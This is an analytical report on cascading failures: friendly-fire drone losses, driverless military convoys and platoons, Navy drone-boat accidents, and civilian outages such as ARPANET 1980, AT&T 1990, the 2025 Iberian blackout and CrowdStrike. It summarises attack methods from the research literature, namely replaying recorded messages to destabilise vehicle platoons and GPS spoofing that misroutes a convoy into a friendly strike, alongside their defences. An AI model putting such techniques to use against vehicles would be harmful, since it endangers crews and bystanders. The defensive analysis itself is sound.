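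In this account, the wrong label led to the jamming, and the jamming made the drone circle, which seemed to confirm the label. This small cascade began with a faulty identification on the Ukrainian side, not an enemy intrusion. Новини Донбасу's *«Вогонь по своїх»*, which also relies on Beskrestnov, puts the jamming before the hostile label. Focus.ua quotes his explanation at length, so its order is probably right, but the whole reconstruction depends on him alone. Neither version mentions false navigation signals.

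An automatic identification friend or foe (IFF) reply might have saved the drone, but Forsal's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował* reports that most drones at the front have no IFF. Similar losses seem to be common. UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони*, citing Business Insider, describes soldiers who shoot or jam any nearby drone because they cannot tell whose it is. A manager at a Ukrainian drone maker called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of frontline equipment losses. However, nobody has published a count, and his company may benefit when the army replaces lost drones. Ukraine's Delta battle-management system now includes a layer for tracking the country's own drones, which could reduce such mistakes.

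Drones can also be lost to friendly fire without any known interference. In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas. According to a joint government statement quoted in The New Republic's *Airspace Shut Down After U.S. Government Shoots Its Own Drone*, the drone had seemed threatening and was in military airspace. The agencies promised to communicate better.

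Interference is a more likely cause in the Baltic states, but the shooting there was deliberate. Ukrainian drones on their way to Russian targets repeatedly entered the region's airspace in 2026. Lithuania blames Russian spoofing and counted 36 spoofing transmitters in May, up from three at the start of 2025 (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). A Ukrainian official also blamed spoofing after a drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia that month (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). If Russia deliberately steered the drone there, the strike was a Russian attack with a Ukrainian weapon rather than friendly fire.

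On 19 May 2026, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia. AFP called this NATO's first interception of a foreign drone in Baltic airspace since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (ETV Bharat, *NATO Jet Shoots Down Stray Ukrainian Drone In Estonia*, 2026). Latvia had warned Estonia of the drone's approach, Estonian radar had confirmed it, and the drone had been identified visually before the F-16 fired, according to Estonian World's *NATO jet shoots down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*. Estonia's defence minister said the decision to shoot it down was based on its course, and his Ukrainian counterpart apologised and welcomed the shootdown. The decision therefore did not depend on mistaking the drone for a Russian one.

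The cause of the detour is less certain. Estonia's foreign minister linked such incidents to jamming, while Lithuania describes spoofing. Ukraine's apology, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026), did not explain what had happened. A drone that drifts after losing its satellite signal may end up in the same place as one that follows false coordinates, so its path alone may not show whether it was jammed or spoofed.

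NATO forces do not fire at every stray drone. When one entered Estonia on 1 September 2026, fighters already in the air held their fire (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On 27 November, Latvia launched an interceptor drone at another intruder but did not identify where the intruder had come from (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

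Belarus, Russia's ally, has also shot down stray drones. Its chief of general staff said air defences destroyed several on the night of 9–10 September 2025 after electronic warfare threw them off course. Telegraf.news' *ПВО ночью сбили дроны над Беларусью и предупредили Польшу и Литву*, which carried his statement, does not say whose they were. In February 2026, Belarusian forces reportedly shot down at least one Russian attack drone over Gomel. The Belarusian outlet Flagshtok, cited in UNIAN's *Летел атаковать Украину*, assumed that the drone had strayed from its route to Ukraine but did not know why.

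A Belarusian defence official said in November that the country fires on stray drones only if it considers them a threat, according to Pozirk's *Official* (2026). But Charter 97's *Российские дроны массово вторгались в Беларусь* (2026) relays Flagshtok's analysis of a night of attacks that month, which found that many of the Russian drones over Belarus may have been routed there on purpose. If the drone over Gomel was also on its planned route, its navigation was working, and the more likely failure was that Russia had not told its ally where the drone would fly.

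## Supply convoys and drone boats that follow one another

A driverless truck in a supply convoy has a simpler job than a drone in a swarm, because it has to follow the path of the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. If the lead vehicle makes a mistake, every truck behind it can therefore repeat it.

### Leader-follower convoys

In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers drive the first vehicle, and driverless trucks repeat its path and adjust their speed to it. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes the version that the US Army tested at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Two soldiers in a lead truck controlled four heavy cargo trucks, which used radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and could also drive off road. Military Times (2021) reports that the trucks covered at least 2,000 miles this way and describes nine followers as typical. Four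 is more likely to be right, because Johnson commanded the company that tested the trucks, and her article gives four as the limit at the time and nine as a goal for the 2030s.

The Army began winding this programme down in 2023 and returned the trucks to ordinary service without their autonomy kits, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). Its replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (Higgins, 2023) reported that the Army paid three companies $14.8 million in December 2023 to build four prototypes each. The Army has since chosen one of them, Carnegie Robotics, and wants a unit to have prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027 (around spring 2027), according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy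 Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

In June 2026 the Army asked Carnegie to submit a proposal for a ten-year production contract. The request, Army Contracting Command's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), says the trucks can move in a convoy, be steered by a soldier using remote control, or follow a planned route by themselves. A truck on a planned route has no crew ahead of it to notice a wrong turn.

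The US Marine Corps is buying driverless vehicles that carry weapons. Forterra (2026), which makes the driving software, announced orders worth $92 million for missile carriers, with deliveries until 2031. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reports a separate contract of nearly $20 million for autonomous vehicles for air-defence units. In its announcement, Forterra says the missile carriers will operate where GPS is unavailable, but doesn't say whether they will follow a leader.

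### String stability

Suppose a lead truck suddenly slows from 15 to 13 metres a second, and the truck behind it reacts half a second late. During that half-second the gap shrinks by 1 metre. If the follower's software is set to keep a fixed gap, the truck has to drop below 13 metres a second for a while to get the metre back. The next truck then has to respond to a larger drop in speed, and may have to slow even more.

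A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Call the ratio between one vehicle's spacing error and that of the vehicle ahead the gain, *g*. If the disturbance starts as an error of *e*₀ and every follower has the same gain, the error at follower number *n* is

*e*ₙ = *e*₀ × *g*ⁿ.

With a gain of 1.1, a 1-metre error grows to about 2.6 metres at the tenth follower, while with a gain of 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.35 metres. All ten trucks respond in both cases, so counting the affected trucks would not reveal the difference. With the higher gain, an 8-metre error would grow to almost 21 metres, enough to close a 20-metre gap and cause a collision near the back of the convoy, though the first few trucks might not come close to one another.

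Longer convoys need better control. If each follower multiplies the error by 1.1 (a gain of 1.1), a 1-metre error grows to about 1.5 metres at the fourth follower and 2.4 metres at the ninth, so a test with four followers could miss a weakness that matters with nine. The gain also depends on how quickly the lead vehicle's speed changes, so a convoy that handles one hard stop well may still amplify slow, repeated speed changes.

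One remedy is to let the gap depend on speed. If each truck stays two seconds behind the one ahead, its target gap falls from 30 metres to 26 when the convoy slows from 15 to 13 metres a second. The follower can brake gently because it doesn't have to recover the lost metre, but the convoy is longer.

Vehicles can also transmit their intended acceleration by radio, so the truck behind can start braking at the same moment as the one ahead and safely stay closer. But a false message can then disturb the convoy too.

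### False messages in a platoon

Researchers call a closely spaced line of communicating vehicles a platoon. *A Cyberattack Detection-Isolation Scheme For CAV Under Changing Driving Environment* (2023) shows in simulation that an attacker can disturb a platoon of connected and automated vehicles (CAVs) by replaying genuine messages. The attacker recorded seven seconds of the second vehicle's acceleration commands and repeatedly sent the recording to the third vehicle. The third vehicle followed these outdated commands, and the platoon lost string stability. A digital signature alone would not stop this attack, because the recorded messages are genuine. The receiver also has to check when the sender made them.

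The detector in that study compared the vehicle's behaviour with what its messages should have produced, and raised an alarm within five seconds. Whether that is soon enough depends on the gap between vehicles. A vehicle that wrongly accelerates by 1 metre per second squared for five seconds ends up 12.5 metres too far forward, unless its own sensors correct it. Military convoys often leave wide gaps so that one explosion cannot destroy two trucks, and these would give the detector more time than the short gaps in motorway platoons.

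Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Control of Platooning Networked Robotic Systems via Dynamic Watermarking*, found that altered messages could cause collisions. Their defence has each vehicle add small, secret random changes to its own driving commands. Genuine data on the platoon's movement should later show the effects of these changes, while forged or replayed data will not. When a vehicle detects an attack, it stops using messages and drives by its own sensors.

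This fallback removes the false data, but the vehicles also lose the benefit of the radio. Vehicles that were close together because they were communicating must widen their gaps during an attack. An adversary who only wants to slow a supply convoy could do so by triggering the fallback.

The defence in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) is designed to keep the platoon together. The experimenters first had the leader speed up and slow down in a regular wave, a standard test of whether a disturbance grows. They then falsified the data passing between the leader and the second vehicle. With the detector off, they tested whether the control software could avoid a collision during an undetected attack. With the detector on, the platoon detected the attack within a few seconds. The software treated a warning sign as an attack only if it lasted half a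 second, which reduced false alarms.

Software on each vehicle then moved the compromised vehicle to the back of the platoon, where no other vehicle depends on its messages. This works on a road with a free overtaking lane but would be much harder on a dirt track, and it does not help if the compromised vehicle carries the only crew.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) used a larger traffic simulation to follow false radio messages through to the vehicle movements they caused. It covered connected vehicles in general, not a platoon. In one case, a stationary vehicle sent a false speed. Another vehicle, moving at 0.57 metres a second, accelerated in response and hit it at 6.57 metres a second, about 24 kilometres an hour. The experimenters traced the collision to the false message using records of the message, the command and the movement.

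Across all the runs with false speeds, the researchers linked 17 collisions to the attack. An attack that flooded the network sent far more messages (234,637) but did not cause the largest rise in collisions. In a run that combined several attacks, seven collisions were linked to false messages, even though the total was the same as in the run with no attack. The combined attack presumably changed the traffic enough to prevent some other collisions, so comparing only the totals would hide the harm it did.

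All four studies deal with road traffic, so their numbers do not apply to Army trucks. Johnson and colleagues mention both an electronic link and sensors on the followers, but do not explain which the software relies on when they disagree. A follower that always used its radar over a conflicting message would be hard to crash by sending it a false speed.

### A false speed and a false route

A false speed changes the gaps between vehicles. Radar and lidar measure those gaps many times a second, so each truck has an independent way to catch the error.

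If the lead truck takes the wrong road, the convoy can follow it towards the enemy and remain string stable, with no change in the gaps between trucks. Making the trucks better at following would only make them copy the wrong path more exactly. The detectors in the platoon experiments would miss the error because they look for a mismatch between what vehicles report and how they move, and here the two would match.

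Catching a false route requires a reference from outside the convoy. The crew of the lead truck may notice that a bridge or village is missing. Software can compare the satellite position with the distance and direction the wheels have travelled, or match lidar measurements to a map. These checks can detect a wrong GPS position, but not a route that somebody altered before departure, because the truck would then be where its instructions put it. Someone has to catch that change by comparing the route in the truck with a copy that the attacker could not reach.

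A shared planning system can send a bad route to more than one convoy. Neya Systems, which makes software for driverless vehicles, won a $5.9 million contract in 2026 to deliver uncrewed boats and trucks that carry fuel. One planning system will direct both, according to the company's announcement in Seapower Magazine, *Neya Systems Wins $6M Large-Scale Autonomous Fuel Distribution Contract* (2026). An error in that system could misdirect both the boats and the trucks, even if they never exchange messages. This would be a common-cause failure.

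### The Navy's drone-boat failures in 2025

Uncrewed boats in US Navy tests have endangered one another and the people around them by stopping or moving at the wrong time. The reports of these tests do not describe the boats as following a leader, and none mentions an attacker.

The first known failure came in May 2025, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, control software made by the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Shelby Holliday and colleagues, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Sherwood News, summarising the same article, reports that more than a dozen shut down. The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked through the night to tow them in, finishing at 9 a.m.

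The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a follow-up report that the newspaper saw, four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military and of repeated safety violations. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. Anduril answered in a blog post that it tests constantly and accepts frequent failure as part of its method: "We do fail… a lot." That is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't address the sailors' complaint about how the company had advised them.

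So many boats idling at once while running the same software suggests a shared flaw, though the published accounts do not identify one. A single towboat can remove one stopped boat, but a dozen that stop together can block the water that other vessels need.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone accelerated, overtook the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Navy command halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures, but did not say whether the engine command came from a person or a malfunction.

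According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that released the lock on the drone's autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. The drone was roped to the towboat, so it could not get that far away however hard it pulled. A rule meant to prevent collisions therefore probably helped cause the accident. The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone, which later turned and moved towards him in the water until another captain put his boat between them.

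The drone ran software from the defence company L3Harris, which said that the operator was not its employee and that the software had been shown to control boats from different makers. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat show its current mode prominently.

A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it in August. The footage shows the struck boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies each made one of the boats.

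A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the capsizing and the collision both involved a combination of software failures and human error, and that onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with outside autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause but described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". Two people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon had also paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Reuters does not say that L3Harris software controlled either boat in the collision, so the pause is weak evidence about the cause.

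The first boat's stall seems to have put it in the other's path, which would make the collision a very short cascade. But the moving boat also failed to avoid the stalled one, and no published account explains whether it did not detect the stalled boat, predicted that it would move, or detected it but could not turn in time.

Stopping was a hazard in both May and July. A stop is safe only if nearby vehicles know about it and have room to respond, and in a convoy the next truck may be seconds behind on a road too narrow for passing. But in June, shutting off the engine would have kept everyone safe. Choosing a safe default is therefore hard even for an unarmed vehicle, and weapons need safe defaults of their own.

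### How a misrouted convoy could be fired on

In this hypothetical scenario, a supply convoy is driving to troops near the front. Johnson and colleagues write that such trucks may deliver to within one to four kilometres of the fighting troops. At 40 kilometres an hour, a convoy that misses its stop could reach them in 90 seconds to six minutes.

Suppose false satellite signals make the lead truck's receiver place it on the planned road when it has taken a different fork. The other trucks follow it. The convoy keeps automatically reporting the false position, so every friendly display shows it on schedule at a point three kilometres from its actual location.

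A friendly drone then detects a column of vehicles moving through an area where there should be no friendly forces. Its own navigation is working, so it reports their true location. Before approving a strike, an officer compares that location with the reported positions of friendly units and finds the nearest one three kilometres away. The officer has done the check correctly, and clears an attack on the convoy. Unlike in the strike near Kandahar, the aim point would be correct, and the error would be in the recorded positions of friendly forces.

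A false route is less dangerous if the convoy's GPS still works, because the convoy reports its true location and the officer should see it there. A strike then becomes likely only if the reports are missing or old. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost seven kilometres from a position it reported ten minutes earlier. An officer could protect it by forbidding fire anywhere within that distance, but this would also shield any enemy nearby. The no-fire zones in Afghanistan and Iraq that stayed in place after troops moved were an early form of the same problem.

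The spoofing also has to leave the drone unaffected. If it shifted both positions equally, they would still match, and the officer would see a friendly unit at the target.

The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a briefing by the office that buys its autonomous systems, lists driverless supply convoys among its aims, along with drones and ground robots that identify targets and pass the data to artillery systems "for immediate prosecution". Faster strikes help against an enemy column that may soon disappear, but they leave less time for someone to ask why a friendly convoy has stopped answering or where its next delivery is.

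The convoy could still be saved if the drone's operator recognised the trucks, or if the crew in the lead vehicle realised they were on the wrong road and called for help. A convoy with no crew would put fewer lives at risk, but nobody aboard could radio that the strike was hitting friendly vehicles. If the first shot destroyed the lead truck, the trucks following it might stop behind the wreck, as they normally should, and remain exposed to a second shot.

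## What power grids, telephone networks and software updates show

The convoys, boats and swarms described so far had a few dozen members at most. Civilian networks have failed on a far larger scale, and engineers have published detailed accounts of how it happened. In each of four such failures, a small fault disabled a large network, but what passed between the nodes differed. It was false messages in the first, true messages in the second, a rise in voltage in the third, and nothing in the fourth.

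### ARPANET, 1980: three messages in a circle

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the American research network from which the Internet grew, became unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the collapse to three copies of one message. He worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, which ran the network.

Small computers called IMPs (interface message processors) carried the traffic. Each IMP regularly sent all the others an update on which neighbours it could reach and how long messages took to get there. It had to send at least one update a minute and could send at most twelve. Every IMP that received a new update passed it to all its neighbours, so it usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

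The IMPs used sequence numbers to recognise old updates and discard them. The numbers ran from 0 to 63 and then started again, so a larger number was not always newer. Update 2, for example, could come just after update 62. Under the rule, update *n* was later than update *m* if

*n* > *m* and *n* − *m* ≤ 32, or *n* < *m* and *m* − *n* > 32.

This works as long as the updates in circulation have numbers close together. At twelve updates a minute, an IMP needs more than two and a half minutes to send 32 of them, and the old ones should have stopped circulating well before then.

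That day, however, three updates from IMP 50 were circulating at once, numbered 8, 40 and 44:

- 40 was later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32.
- 44 was later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4.
- 8 was later than 44, because 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

An IMP that held update 8 therefore accepted 40, then 44, then 8 again, and sent each one to its neighbours. The IMPs spent most of their processing time on these updates and ran out of memory for the short messages they used to test their lines, so they declared working lines dead.

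The three updates were identical except for their numbers, which in binary are 101100 (44), 101000 (40) and 001000 (8). Rosen concluded that faulty hardware had twice turned a 1 into a 0. Each update carried a checksum, a number calculated from its contents to reveal any later change. But to resend an update, an IMP rebuilt it from a table in its memory, and no checksum protected the table. The IMP could therefore send a corrupted update number in a message with a valid checksum. Likewise, a digital signature on a fused track cannot reveal an error that entered the sender's memory before signing.

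The hardware could detect lost bits, but the operators had turned this feature off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until somebody visited it.

IMP 50 was already off the network during the collapse, so disconnecting the source could not have helped. Restarting one IMP didn't help either, because its neighbours sent it the bad updates again. Within an hour the engineers knew they could fix the problem by making every IMP ignore updates from IMP 50. Delivering that instruction took several more hours, because they could reach the unattended machines only through the network that had failed. Restarting all the IMPs at the same moment would have ended the trouble at once.

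The engineers planned to change "≤ 32" in the rule to "< 32". Update 40 would then no longer count as later than 8, and the circle would be broken. But updates 0, 21 and 42 would still form a circle, and Rosen did not promise that the change would prevent related failures. He wanted the IMPs to detect when any process was using too much of the machine, whatever the reason.

### AT&T, 1990: a recovering switch disables its neighbours

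On 15 January 1990, AT&T, which carried most American long-distance calls, lost about half its capacity for roughly nine hours (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Kemp (1990) posted the company's technical explanation of the failure online as *AT&T Crash Statement*.

A switch in New York had a minor hardware problem and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. It signalled the switches connected to it to stop sending calls, and they recorded it as out of service. When it recovered, it began sending them calls again. The first call caused a processor in each neighbouring switch to start updating its record of which switches were working. For a few seconds, a software flaw left that processor vulnerable. If two more calls arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged its data, and it shut down to restart. A backup processor took over, but another close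 pair of calls could disable that too.

The neighbouring switch then dropped out of the signalling network. Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, explained that a switch in this state shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem, according to Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*. But when the switch came back, the calls it sent out made other switches drop out too.

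The New York switch was working again and the calls were real, so a program that looked for false messages would have let all of these messages through. The harm came from how the receiving switches handled them. In mid-December AT&T had installed the same flawed software in all 114 of its switches of this type, and the backup processor in each switch had the flaw as well. The failure spread because the switches shared this flaw and sent each other the messages that triggered it. Until then, the flaw had stayed hidden for a month.

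*All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper (Burke, 1995), traces the flaw to one misplaced instruction in the recovery software. The update had removed a check to save time. Seese said that in the old software, a recovering switch signalled that it was working, and neighbouring switches confirmed this before changing their records. After the update, they treated the first call from the recovering switch as confirmation.

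Engineers stopped the cascade by cutting the number of signalling messages, and the next day AT&T went back to the old software. An invented example shows why fewer messages could stop the cascade while the flaw was still there. Suppose a recovering switch is linked to 50 others and has a 4 per cent chance of disabling each. Each failed switch then disables 2 more on average, a number called *R*. Two messages must arrive very close together to trigger the flaw, so halving the traffic leaves only about a quarter as many dangerous pairs. The chance falls to about 1 per cent and *R* to 0.5, so the failure dies out.

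The case points to a risk in military networks when a node reconnects, because a returning node changes the data its neighbours hold. Designers tend to worry more about nodes dropping out. In 1988, a British ship joining the data link brought the reused track number into the tactical picture on USS Vincennes.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: voltage and disconnections

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E, the association of grid operators, summarised the findings in a briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind to involve excessive voltage.

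To keep voltage within limits, grid operators have to manage reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and this raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing it.

Spain's grid had little or no margin between the highest voltage its rules allowed and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The rules let the 400-kilovolt network rise briefly to 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. In Portugal the upper limit was 420.

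In the half-hour before the blackout, operators dealt with two episodes of power swinging back and forth across the grid. They reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which reduce voltage, when the swings lowered it. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch the rest on by hand.

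Many of Spain's wind and solar plants made matters worse because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Such a plant might absorb 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts, but only 10 if its output drops to 50 megawatts, however high the voltage is. In the last minute or so, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and the voltage climbed.

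At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of the high voltage, which cut off 355 megawatts of generation. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and then 928 megawatts across several provinces within about two seconds. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. By 12:33:19 the two countries were losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid, and five seconds later the last link to France had disconnected.

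Each plant disconnected to protect its own equipment, which put neighbouring plants at greater risk. Some were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or to disconnect immediately, even if the voltage rise was brief.

The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They were designed to cut off some customers when generation fell short. Here the problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers tends to raise voltage further because it lightens the load on the lines. The grid was running out of capacity to absorb reactive power, and the panel's simulations indicated that a larger reserve of that capacity could have prevented the cascade, but that more heavy spinning generators would not have kept the two countries in step with Europe.

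The reconstruction has gaps because some plant owners had no fault recordings and many clocks were too inaccurate to fix the exact order of events, according to the panel's warnings quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026). The cause of some early disconnections is therefore unknown, but the link between rising voltage and the large losses that followed is well supported. In October 2025, the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, The Sun reports.

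### CrowdStrike, 2024: millions of machines and no infection

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. More than 8 million of them crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

The software on the computers expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). When the software looked for the 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but the checking program was also built for 21 inputs, so it found nothing wrong. According to SC Media, no test had covered an update that required a specific value in the 21st field.

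This was a common-cause failure. The file would have crashed a computer even without a network connection, and crashed computers did not spread the failure to others on their network that lacked the file. *R* was therefore zero, even though millions of machines failed.

Protection has to be in place before the faulty file arrives. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a hundred of the computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million, provided somebody noticed and stopped the release. Releasing in stages takes longer, which matters for software meant to block new attacks quickly. Recovery was slow compared with the release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

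CrowdStrike and outside reviewers found that an attacker could not have used this bug to take over a computer. But an adversary who gained control of a shared update system would not need such a bug and could send the same harmful file to every platform that accepts its updates.

### When the survivors take on the load

Dobson points out in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* that a cascade lets a modest attack on well-chosen components do widespread damage. The simplest models of cascades involve only load and capacity.

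Suppose five nodes each carry a load of 1, and the survivors equally share the load of any node that fails. When one fails, the other four carry 5/4 = 1.25 each. All four then fail if each has a capacity of 1.2, but the cascade stops after the first failure if each has a capacity of 1.3.

The margin is thin even in the second case. If another node fails for an unrelated reason, the remaining three each have to carry about 1.67 (5/3), and they fail too. If only the failed node's two nearest neighbours can take on its load, each carries 1.5 and fails, although the group has enough spare capacity. A larger group is safer if all the nodes can share the load: fifty nodes with a capacity of 1.3 can lose eleven without overloading the rest.

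In air defence, ships can take over a damaged neighbour's work only if they are close enough, so a fleet's average spare capacity is a poor predictor of whether a particular ship can cope.

### Networks that depend on each other

In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a model of two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them, which run on the stations' electricity. Each node has one partner in the other network, and if one stops, the other does too. A node also stops if it loses its connection to the main group in its own network. A few failures can therefore cut off other nodes, whose partners then stop. This can cut off more nodes in the second network, and the failures can continue back and forth between the two.

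Suppose both networks have links placed at random, with an average of *k* links per node. If a share *p* of the nodes survives the initial damage, the share *P* still working at the end satisfies

*P* = *p* × (1 − e⁻ᵏᴾ)².

The bracket is the chance that a node still has a connection to the main group. It is squared because the node and its partner both need one. In a single network the bracket appears only once, so it can withstand much more damage. With four links per node, a single network keeps a main group until more than 75 per cent of its nodes are damaged, while the linked pair collapses when the damage passes about 39 per cent. At that point the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from almost a third to practically none.

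Earlier work found that networks with a few highly connected hubs usually withstand random failures well, because most failures hit minor nodes. In the model, however, two such networks that depend on each other are more fragile than networks with evenly spread links, as *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) notes. A hub may depend on a minor node in the other network and stop working when that node does.

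The main objection to applying this model to real infrastructure is that it makes nodes too dependent on their partners. A node stops working if one partner fails, whereas in earlier models a certain fraction of its neighbours had to fail. A real control centre may have batteries, a generator and a second supplier, and a military headquarters may have satellite links as well as cables. If many nodes can work for a while without their partners, the collapse may be gradual rather than abrupt, or may not happen at all.

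A further objection is that connection is a poor measure of whether equipment works. The Spanish power plants disconnected because of the voltage, although they still had lines to the grid. The collapse did not require a communications failure. Dependence between the power and communications networks mattered more afterwards, when voice systems failed at local grid operators and power plants and slowed the recovery. Similarly, the ARPANET engineers needed the network in order to repair it.

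Treating all nodes as alike is also a problem. *A network perspective on assessing system architectures* (Potts, Sartor et al., 2020) applied network models to the design of a real military communications system. The system withstood the random removal of nodes fairly well but was more vulnerable to the removal of selected ones. However, the nodes included components, software, functions and services. It is clear what destroying a radio means, but less clear what it means for a "function" to fail or how that failure passes to software. Potts and colleagues considered this the most basic problem with the method.

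### A model of a combat network

In *Robustness of double-layer group-dependent combat network with cascading failure*, Yu, Xiao and Cui (2022) adapted these ideas to war. Two of the three worked at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy. Their simulated force has two layers. One has 150 nodes with military tasks: 50 gather intelligence, 40 process it, 30 make decisions and 30 attack. The other has 100 communication nodes that carry messages between the military nodes.

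The military nodes depend on the communication nodes, but not the reverse. This dependence is also looser than in the 2010 model. Each military node relies on five communication nodes and, under the standard settings, can lose four of them before it fails from lack of communications. It also fails if it loses contact with the main group or has too much work. When a military node fails, its work passes to others of the same type, so a decision-maker's work never passes to a sensor.

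An overloaded node's chance of failing rises steadily from zero at its capacity to one at 1.3 times its capacity. In the five-node example with a capacity of 1.2, a load of 1.25 would give each of the four remaining nodes a 14 per cent chance of failing. All four would survive that round about 55 per cent of the time, whereas under the simple rule they would always fail.

Yu and colleagues generated 300 networks of each of three types and removed up to 40 per cent of the nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected. Their score combined the size of the largest connected group with the number of complete chains from a sensor, through processing and command, to a weapon. Attacks on the best-connected nodes generally did more damage than random ones, but the difference was small in two of the three network types when the targets were communication nodes. The force held up better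 when military nodes could lose more of their communications and still work, had more spare capacity or tolerated more overload.

Giving the communication nodes more capacity made almost no difference. When every chain from sensor to weapon had broken, more than half of the communication network was still connected. These results may depend on the chosen settings, since each military node could rely on five communication nodes, so it would be risky to conclude that real forces can neglect their communications.

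The study uses only simulations, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data from real combat networks because of secrecy. The simulated networks change during the fighting only through failures. The model also leaves out distance and time, so one weapon can take over from another however far apart they are.

### Which comparison fits friendly fire

All the load and dependence models above are limited as models of friendly fire because they treat each node as either working or stopped. No node stopped near Kandahar in 2001, so a model that counts working nodes would have shown no failure in the network.

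A force with more chains from sensors to weapons scores higher in the simulation by Yu and colleagues, because it can lose some and still attack. But if one sensor reports friendly troops as a target, each extra chain is another way for that report to reach a weapon. Adding chains without adding checks could therefore raise a force's score and also make it more likely to hit its own side.

A partial failure is often the most dangerous state for friendly forces. USS Gettysburg lost much of its ability to recognise friendly jets, but its missiles still worked. If the fault had also disabled the missiles, both jets would have landed. A useful model would therefore have to track identification and firepower separately, and rate a node that can shoot but cannot identify friendly forces as worse than one that has stopped working.

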